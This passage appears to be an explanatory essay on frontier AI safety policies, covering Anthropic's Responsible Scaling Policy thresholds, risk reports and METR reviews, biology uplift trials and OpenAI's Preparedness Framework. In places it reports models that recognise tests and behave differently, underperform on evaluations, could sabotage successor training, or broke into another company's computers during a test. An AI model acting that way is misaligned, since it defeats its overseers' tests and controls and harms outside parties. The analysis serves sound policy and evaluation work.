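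Until 2026, Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the ordinary level. ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and theft of the model's weights. These protections included classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined because it could not yet tell what models several generations away would need.

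### When to test again

Under the first version, Anthropic had to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to account for improvements made after training. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a new algorithm achieves the same performance with a third of the operations, a training run with as many operations as before has three times the effective compute.

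The policy therefore had two triggers in sequence. Anthropic used a measure of change to decide when to test, and the test results to decide whether to add safeguards. If the first trigger missed an important change, the second could not take effect until the next scheduled test.

The first version also called for a sixfold buffer, so that tests would trigger a warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. A model that fell just short of triggering the warning could quadruple its effective compute before its next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below that level (6 ÷ 4). The buffer works only if testers know how dangerous abilities grow with effective compute. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer and could not confidently predict one with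 its techniques.

The review also found that one round of tests finished three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers, so they could have underestimated what the model could do. Anthropic considered the risk from all of these lapses minimal. It also found that, because tests were due every three months, its teams spent time running them that they could have spent improving them.

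Version 2.0, in October 2024, extended the interval to six months and dropped the sixfold buffer. It also replaced a fixed list of tests with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. If Anthropic could not make that case, it had to add safeguards even without proof of danger.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic applied that rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not clearly rule out that the model could give dangerous help with weapons. It had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, stayed at ASL-2.

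Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the threat was that many people would get access to a model without its filters, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a way of prompting that defeats the filters on any subject) than through theft. Anthropic also reasoned that relatively few employees would be capable of stealing the model. This reasoning follows from the threat model, but a company that edits a standard just before it has to meet it will find it hard to show that the deadline didn't influence the change.

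Nobody knows whether the activation was a false alarm. If it was, the damage was limited, because Anthropic found it could run the safeguards at reasonable cost. Anthropic would have found it much harder to act under the same uncertainty if the policy had required it to stop training.

### The zone of ambiguity

By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, which left the company in the grey zone that Karnofsky described. Anthropic (2026) called this a "zone of ambiguity" when it announced version 3.0 that February. A long laboratory trial had not resolved the ambiguity, and more powerful models were available by the time such trials ended.

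The ambiguity had not stopped Anthropic from protecting its own models, but it did undermine the thresholds as a way to persuade other companies and governments to act, which they were also meant to do. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would be evidence everyone could recognise. A company that can say only that it hasn't ruled out a danger has a weak case for asking its competitors to accept the same burdens.

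Anthropic gave two further reasons for rewriting the policy. The American government had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in AI safety, and one company might not be able to provide the safeguards that future models would need. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which describes the highest security level as "currently not possible". That level is meant to stop priority operations by the most capable state hackers.

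### The end of the unconditional pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The commitment applied whatever other developers did. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would have to pause.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its own plans include keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that some of them were unilateral commitments under the old policy. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it treats as targets to grade itself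 against.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both of which concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
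- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument about its own. It will then delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither promise covers a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards, which may well be the most dangerous case. Under the rule that protected Opus 4 in 2025, uncertainty about a model led to more precaution. The promise to delay, however, does not apply when Anthropic is uncertain about a competitor. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

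The company defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this had not yet happened but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), considers halting AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

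Karnofsky expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. A commenter in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls instead that Anthropic employees, in almost every conversation on the subject, had described the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

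Both accounts can be true, since a contract with an escape clause is still a commitment, and people who rely on it may never read the clause. The argument that future safeguards may be impossible is weaker than it looks, because the old policy already required a pause in that case. The pause would be long and expensive, but the promise would still be coherent. The case for version 3 therefore depends mostly on the claim that a pause by Anthropic alone would leave the world less safe. That depends on how close and how careful its competitors are, which outsiders can't judge very well.

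### Risk compared with what rivals already offer

The same reasoning underlies marginal risk analysis, in which a developer judges its model by how much danger it adds beyond what other companies' models already pose. If a would-be attacker can get equally good advice elsewhere, withholding one model might achieve little.

Suppose an attacker tries five companies' models, each with an independent 50 percent chance of giving the dangerous help. The chance that at least one gives it is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97 percent. If one company withdraws its model, the chance falls to about 94 percent. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds only about three percentage points, but if all five withdrew their models, the chance would fall to zero.

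Marginal analysis also shares a weakness with the predicate system for medical devices. Both compare a new product with whatever is already on the market, whether or not anyone has shown that to be safe. If a careless company releases a dangerous model, every later model of similar ability looks less risky.

Anthropic places some limits on the argument. In the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months, it must still assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. If it judges the risk from such systems across the industry to be high and relies partly on marginal analysis to go ahead, it must also describe how it compares with competitors, what good its continued work would do, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the analysis plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board,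 must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy can approve it.

These steps make the argument harder to use casually, but they set no level of absolute risk at which Anthropic would have to stop regardless of what its competitors were doing.

### The four thresholds in version 3.4

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version in early December. It has four thresholds:

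| Threshold | When a model or system reaches it | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | It could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections |
| New chemical or biological weapons | It could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need, for a weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more | Extend protections of at least that strength to more uses |
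| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely on it heavily and give it access to sensitive systems, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on its abilities, its propensities, how staff monitor it and the overall risk |
| Automated research | It could do the work of large teams of top researchers, or speed that work up dramatically | Attempt ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical AI development, and test the model's behaviour and safeguards more thoroughly |

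The third threshold is a mixed case because it depends partly on how people use the system. The same model might reach it inside an AI company, where it could tamper with its successor's training, but not in an office where it only drafts letters.

In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic asks developers for a strong argument that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. For automated research, that argument should cover attacks by top-tier states and by the company's own insiders, including its chief executive. Anthropic now prefers such arguments to fixed lists of controls, which it found too rigid, but acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument.

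The policy also requires Anthropic to publish new risk analyses of some models between Risk Reports, a rule the company refined in version 3.3, in May 2026. It must publish one when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For a model used only internally, it must publish within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research.

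This novelty trigger counts only differences in capability or risk, and it no longer has a numerical threshold like the fourfold increase. Anthropic compares the new model with those it has analysed, not simply with the last one it released, so a series of small improvements should eventually add up to a significant one. That helps prevent the kind of drift seen in medical devices. However, the risk discussion in a system card, the document that accompanies a model's release, counts as an analysis. A superficial discussion there could reset the comparison even if nobody had studied the accumulated change in depth.

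### The AI research threshold

Anthropic currently applies the fourth threshold only to AI research, which it considers easier to assess than other fields. A breakthrough there could also bring all the other dangers sooner. The threshold is reached if either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI capabilities improve twice as fast and automated research plausibly contributed a lot to the speedup.

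Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. Because progress compounds, this squares the yearly growth factor instead of doubling it. In Anthropic's example, the computing power used for training triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At twice that rate, it would grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81 in a year.

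Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily be enough to double the growth rate of effective compute. Suppose it doubled the rate of algorithmic progress, from threefold to ninefold a year, while computing power still tripled. Effective compute would then grow 27-fold, which is one and a half times the original rate (ln 27 ÷ ln 9 = 1.5). For effective compute to grow 81-fold without faster growth in computing power, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year, or three times their original rate of progress.

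Anthropic compares the new rate with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate it observed without such help over at least three generations of models. The new rate must be double each of these, and the trend must also seem likely to produce further acceleration if it continues.

The company revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that it has been hard to apply. Under the July revision, the threshold is not met if progress holds steady or slows, even if it would have slowed much more without AI. Anthropic excluded this case because the threshold is meant to catch the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. The exclusion is reasonable for that purpose, but it means that AI could be doing much of the research without meeting the threshold, if progress from other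 sources, such as larger data centres, slowed enough to hide the effect.

In February 2026, under the previous policy, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of two AI research thresholds, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it liked. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, because it had promised one for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. That promise only required comparing the model with an earlier one, which was easier than judging whether it had crossed the threshold.

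### How Anthropic judged its models in August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the models then in use were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from their known misbehaviour was low. It considers severe, widespread and unnoticed misalignment very unlikely, but rates Anthropic's safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model did have it. The argument on this point therefore relies more on such a model not existing than on being able to contain it.

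Anthropic's evidence includes the safety record of its earlier models, which it argues makes this kind of misalignment less likely in the new ones. That record is most useful if the new models resemble the old. The limitations listed in the report include the possibility that abilities and propensities change suddenly with scale, and that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

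On AI research, Anthropic concluded in the August report that leading indicators pointed to acceleration by less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked this conclusion using a private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

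The two organisations nearly agreed on the numbers. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated that the figures in the private report implied acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 would turn the ninefold yearly increase into a 76-fold one (9^1.97 ≈ 76), compared with 81-fold at the threshold, and no available measurement is precise enough to distinguish the two. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, in a separate assessment published on the same day as its review, estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

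Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster, though METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Review by an outsider with full access is better than a company judging itself, but the public still has to trust the reviewer.

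On 10 November Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner quotes the company as saying it based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published its view that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

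The capability trigger had in effect become an anticipated-outcome trigger, like the ones for gain-of-function research. There is good reason to use a forecast, because test scores show faster progress only after the research that caused it has happened. Anthropic acknowledged in the same filing that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But Anthropic did not make the forecast public. The filing did not identify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expected from them, or when.

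The practical effect was also unclear. A model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable", so the two promises to delay cover it and any heavily redacted Risk Report on it requires outside review. But Anthropic had declared the threshold met without naming an existing model that met it, and said it was still working out the implications.

### Restrictions that no threshold required

Anthropic took some of its most visible precautions in 2026 without a threshold requiring them. In April the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and gave access only to selected organisations for defensive security work. None of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerned cyberattacks, and the company stated at the time that the policy had not required the restriction. OpenAI's framework does include a cybersecurity threshold.

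Anthropic still based the decision on a capability it had measured, but it had not set a threshold in advance or stated a point at which the restriction would end. A company that did only what Anthropic's thresholds required could have put the same model on general sale. The case therefore shows that the thresholds did not cover a danger that security researchers had discussed for years.

It also shows the value of leaving room for judgment. Version 3.1, which took effect the same month, clarified that Anthropic could pause development or take similar measures whenever it saw fit, even if the policy did not require them. This freedom lets a company respond to dangers its rules omit. But competitors and governments cannot predict when it will do so, and its leaders would break no promise by deciding differently next time.

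Anthropic used this freedom again in the autumn. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the training delay. The company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is some evidence that a developer can pause briefly while its competitors continue, although it doesn't show that the company could sustain the open-ended pause that the old pledge might have required.

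Anthropic also announced that it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors. This is almost the simplest form of novelty trigger, since it applies to every new frontier model regardless of test results, and the wait ends automatically. It avoids the measurement problems of the AI research threshold, but how much it slows progress depends on how often new models appear. If a company finished one every 60 days, a 14-day wait would keep each model out of research for about a quarter of the time before the next arrived. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, which at that pace would cover the whole interval. He said Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time.

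## What tests of dangerous capability can and cannot show

Anthropic had trouble with its AI research threshold largely because the capability was hard to measure, and every capability trigger has some version of this problem. Biology is a useful example because developers have tested models there for years, and researchers have since run a large laboratory trial that helps show what the cheaper tests miss.

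### Exam questions

The cheapest test to run is an exam, in which testers ask a model questions about biology and compare its score with experts' scores. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, covers practical problems that arise in virus laboratories, and some of its questions include images.

Until about 2025, developers relied on low scores to rule out serious danger. A co-author of the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), reports that OpenAI's o3 model then outperformed 94 percent of virologists on questions in their own specialties, and that models now beat experts on most biology exams. According to *Section 2*, a set of unofficial notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, that model had scored 57 percent on the virology test by April 2026, compared with 22 percent for experts.

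Testers call an exam saturated when the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them. The virology test still leaves room for improvement above 57 percent, but it has lost its main use in safety policy because a developer can't cite a score well above the experts' as evidence that a model lacks the ability it tests.

A high score is also weak evidence of danger, because exams mostly test knowledge that people have written down, which language models learn from. Experts write the questions in technical terms that a beginner might not know to use. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) adds that exams leave out manual skill and don't show whether a novice would notice a wrong answer.

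### Trials with and without AI

A controlled trial measures uplift, meaning how much better people do with a model than without one. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a trial in which novices attempted eight sets of biology problems on computers, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9), and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores.

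The advantage was much smaller in a real laboratory. Earlier hands-on studies were mostly short or had ten participants or fewer, so Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off, and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without instructors on safe tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff judging the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

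Four of the people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of those without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Other results from the trial favoured AI. More people in the AI group managed to keep human cells growing (69 percent against 55 percent), and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the interval of 0.74 to 2.62 includes 1, which would mean no effect.

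The trial was inconclusive mainly because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rate they saw without AI, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The usual approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.64 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²

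where p and q are the success rates without and with AI, and the two constants correspond to a one-sided 5 percent test and an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. For a doubling from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, n is about 250, more than three times the size of the actual groups.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) question some people's conclusion from the trial that hands-on skill protects society from novices with chatbots. They checked the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before doing any laboratory work. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group were counted as choosing correctly, but many of them had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones. Only 29 went on to use a combination and a method that could have worked.

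Twelve people succeeded at this task, which is 21 percent of the 56 but 41 percent of the 29 who chose correctly. Some of those who chose wrongly might have failed in the lab anyway, so 41 percent is an upper estimate. Still, bad advice from the models explains part of the poor result, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

The main weakness of a long trial as a trigger for safeguards is that its results can be out of date by the time they appear. Four new frontier models came out during one eight-week trial, and its results appeared about six months after the last session. By then, many users had already replaced the models it tested.

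### Weak elicitation

Testers can underestimate a model if they don't bring out its full ability. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked each to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the grading criteria. But one-sentence hints showed that the agents had relevant knowledge they had failed to use. An attacker who knew enough to give such hints could get more from the same model than its score suggests.

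Zhang found a similar gap. Models working alone often outscored the novices who used them. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. Using the models more might not have closed the gap, because people who did so were no better at growing cells.

A test score can also become outdated after a model's release, when other people build tools around the model. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* contrasts GPT-4, which could explain how to use protein-design software, with recent agents that can run some of the design work themselves. A model that gave only advice in its developer's tests may be able to do more once someone connects it to the right software.

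Under METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for company policies, testers should try as hard to elicit dangerous capabilities as a malicious person with full access to the weights might, including by training the model further to attempt harmful tasks. Outside evaluators often can't do this. METR (2026) had ordinary programming access and some information from Anthropic when it tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. METR was uncertain, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. It had much more internal information for its later assessment of Anthropic.

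### Refusals and recognising a test

A model may do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge because it refuses to answer. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that refusals could lower scores in several of its biology tests, so Anthropic ran many of these tests on an earlier version of the model trained without the usual safeguards. That version still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks, though Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

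Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic looks for this in its behavioural audits by examining a model's internal activity, then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test appeared to influence something the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

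Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour, which is Cheema's main complaint. A model that recognises a test could behave better than usual, which would make an audit too reassuring, or try less hard, which would make a capability test understate what it can do. The 43 percent figure comes from audits of behaviour, so it doesn't show whether, or how much, this awareness affects biology scores.

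### Dangers outside the test

The laboratory trial covered only one danger, that a novice might do work that normally requires training. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials, so even a high success rate would not have shown that they could do the same work without that support. The trial also provided almost no evidence about trained scientists, who may need less help to do more damage.

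In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. A test of undergraduates learning to use a pipette shows little about the risk from such scientists.

OpenAI has tried to test for dangers it can't name in advance. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's concern that scientific creativity could open threatening lines of research that are "hard to anticipate". In one new test, the model must invent computational methods for biology, and OpenAI scores their accuracy and novelty separately. The test is a sensible addition, but a high score would show only that the model is creative. Someone would still have to work out what harm that creativity makes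 possible.

### Ability and propensity

Even an accurate measurement of ability reveals little about propensity, which is what a model tends to do. For example, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched or exceeded Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on every reported test of cyber ability. But when Anthropic tested it as an agent, without the extra safeguards used in its products, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

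How much a model's propensity to cause harm matters depends on the threat. Someone who steals the model's weights can train it to stop refusing, so its good behaviour offers little protection. If the concern is that the model will cause harm on its own initiative, its propensity matters as much as its ability, and even small changes in training can alter that propensity.

### Above, below or unclear

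Testers may show that a model is above a threshold, show that it is below, or fail to rule out that it is above. In the laboratory trial, the conclusion depends on where the threshold is set. If a policy set it at tripling novices' success rate, the trial's upper limit of 2.62 would place the mid-2025 models below it, at least for those tasks and people. The same data could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold of doubling.

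The policy's default then determines what happens:

| Conclusion | Default: add safeguards unless the model is shown to be below | Default: add safeguards only if the model is shown to be above |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to be above | Add | Add |
| Shown to be below | Don't add | Don't add |
| Cannot rule out | Add | Don't add |

The two defaults differ only in the last row, where many current models seem to fall. METR's template uses the stricter default. If testers can't rule out a dangerous capability, the developer must halt development and deployment until the matching protections are in place. The opposite default gives developers a reason to test badly, since a weak or ambiguous test would never trigger precautions.

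Anthropic found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed the threshold for known weapons, so it treated the model as though it had. It concluded that the model was below the threshold for new weapons, because the model rarely had original ideas, showed poor strategic judgment and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic still restricted access to some advanced biology.

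The second conclusion relied heavily on a few people's opinions. Experts tried to plan an attack with the model's help and rated that help from 0 (no better than textbooks or a simple search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading specialist). The median rating among biologists was 2, and no expert gave a 4. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it a 0. With so few ratings, Anthropic can't easily tell whether the chemists disagreed because of the model or because of how each of them used it.

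Anthropic also judges new models partly by comparing them with previous ones. It found only modest gains in Mythos 5.1 over its predecessors, and then only modest differences between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. These comparisons resemble the chains of equivalence in medical devices, where every step looks small. This is less of a problem if testers also check each model against the fixed description of the threshold, as Anthropic does when it looks for the disqualifying weaknesses.

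The steps between models aren't always small. In an exercise with Mythos 5.2, teams had 16 hours to develop plans with the model's help. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for the work done with Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model was below the threshold for new weapons, but asks what numbers would have put it above. If a company doesn't decide this before the test, it can interpret almost any result as falling short.

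### How far below the threshold the alarm should be

A safety buffer can compensate for some of these errors if it is large enough. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can complete 60 out of 100 tasks, and expects better prompts and tools could later multiply its score by 1.5. The developer must then set the alarm at 40 tasks (60 ÷ 1.5). A model that completes 45 tasks is below the danger threshold today, but later improvements could raise its score to about 68.

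If further training might also multiply the score by 1.2 before the next test, the developer has to lower the alarm to 60 ÷ (1.5 × 1.2), or about 33. A cautious developer would also allow for measurement error by comparing the top of the score's 95 percent interval with the alarm. GPT-6 Astra scored 41 percent on LabBench, with an interval of 34 to 48 percent, so the developer would use 48 percent.

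Multiplying success rates doesn't work near the top of the scale, because the result can exceed 100 percent. Testers can multiply the odds of success instead. Suppose the level of concern is a 60 percent success rate, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If later elicitation could double the odds, the alarm should be set at 0.75 to 1, a success rate of about 43 percent.

A developer that knows the factor can easily calculate where to set the alarm, but nobody can measure the effect of a technique that doesn't exist yet. In its template, METR asks developers to study how scores rise with more elicitation effort, which would let them estimate the factor for known techniques. A developer could instead assume a large factor, but a factor of three would put the alarm in the example at 20 tasks, and many harmless models would set it off.

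### The case for acting on imperfect tests

Despite these errors, the tests have given useful warnings. Exam scores were rising well before anyone had good laboratory evidence, and Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in May 2025, nine months before the laboratory trial's results appeared. OpenAI's tests also led it to conclude that its Astra model had reached a threshold during development. The trial's results, however, surprised most experts and forecasters, and several lowered their estimates of the current risk.

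Early action also gave developers time to build safeguards. According to METR, building the classifiers that screen biology requests probably took teams of engineers months. A company that waited for proof of danger might have had to release a dangerous model without these classifiers or delay the release while building them.

Blocking biology requests also hinders some legitimate scientists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests it blocked on Claude Fable 5 by about 85 percent because too many were harmless. The company kept its restrictions on virology and toxicology. The original filter was evidently far too broad, but a developer can correct such a mistake fairly quickly, and real use helps show which blocks are unnecessary.

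### Better tests

The trial's co-author proposes in the METR article that researchers run laboratory trials about every six months, independently of company release schedules. Developers would still run quick tests on each new model, and the trials would show how far to trust those tests. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, less than some question sets cost, and adding another model to a trial is cheap. Staffing is harder, since the 2025 trial took four people more than a year.

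This schedule works only if a developer can strengthen its safeguards after a bad result, so it doesn't suit models with published weights. The article also excludes cases where even a few months of elevated risk would be intolerable.

Other proposals concern what researchers measure. Hong and colleagues recommend tracking progress through each step of a task, because counting only complete successes wastes most of the data when few people finish. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks that use raw experimental data, because the tidy figures in scientific papers hide the ambiguity of daily laboratory work. Under METR's template, developers would publish in advance which scores are low enough to make them confident that a model is safe and which scores they would expect from a dangerous model. That would largely answer Mowshowitz's question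 and let outsiders see how wide the range of inconclusive scores is.

Trials with experts would fill the largest gap, but they are much harder to run. Trained scientists are hard to recruit, and researchers can't grade work on a new design against an established protocol, as they can with a novice's cell culture. The trials would also need closer supervision, because a successful experiment might produce dangerous knowledge.

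## OpenAI's Astra model and the threshold it reached in development

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI slowed work on its unreleased Astra model after concluding that the model might have reached the highest cybersecurity level in the company's safety policy. This capability-based trigger applied while Astra was still in development. A few weeks earlier, other OpenAI models had broken into another company's computers during a test. Astra took no part in that attack, and OpenAI had not placed any of the models involved at the highest level, so the trigger did not apply to them.

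### Novelty inside the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI first published its policy in December 2023. The version that applied to Astra, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from April 2025. OpenAI sets thresholds for a danger only if it meets five criteria:

- Plausible. Someone can describe how frontier AI would lead to the harm.
- Measurable. Testers have, or can build, tests that closely track the potential for harm.
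- Severe. The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Net new. Without frontier AI, the same kind of attacker could not cause the harm at the same scale or cost.
- Instantaneous or irremediable. People would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to prevent it once the process had begun.

The fourth criterion concerns the novelty of the harm. A model can meet it only by giving people a new way to cause severe harm, whether the model was built by a conventional method or a completely new one.

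OpenAI suggests comparing each model with the tools available in 2021. A fixed date keeps the baseline from drifting, which happens when regulators compare each medical device with a recent one. If OpenAI compared each model with the previous year's, an attack that AI first made possible in 2025 would no longer count as new in 2026.

Three kinds of capability met the criteria in 2025: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical.

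| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Significantly increases an existing route to severe harm | Creates a meaningful risk of a new route to severe harm "with no ready precedent" |
| Safeguards | Needed before release, with security controls during development | Needed during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model |
| Cybersecurity threshold | Automates entire attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
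| Self-improvement threshold | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI uses novelty in this capability trigger both to help decide which dangers to track and to separate the Critical level from the High one. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes Critical capabilities as ones that could open "unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". It makes sense to be stricter about these because experience with earlier models is little help in predicting a harm that has never happened.

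The measurability criterion tends to exclude novel dangers, because they are often the hardest to test for. OpenAI put several of these in a list of "research categories", which had proposed responses but no High or Critical thresholds. They included a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions without direction, and its ability and propensity to undermine its safeguards. The 2023 version of the Preparedness Framework also had a category for "unknown unknowns". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, welcomes the category's removal on the grounds that it "never made sense and OpenAI ignored it".

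The same critique calls the Critical threshold for cybersecurity "extremely high" and points out that OpenAI had not worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

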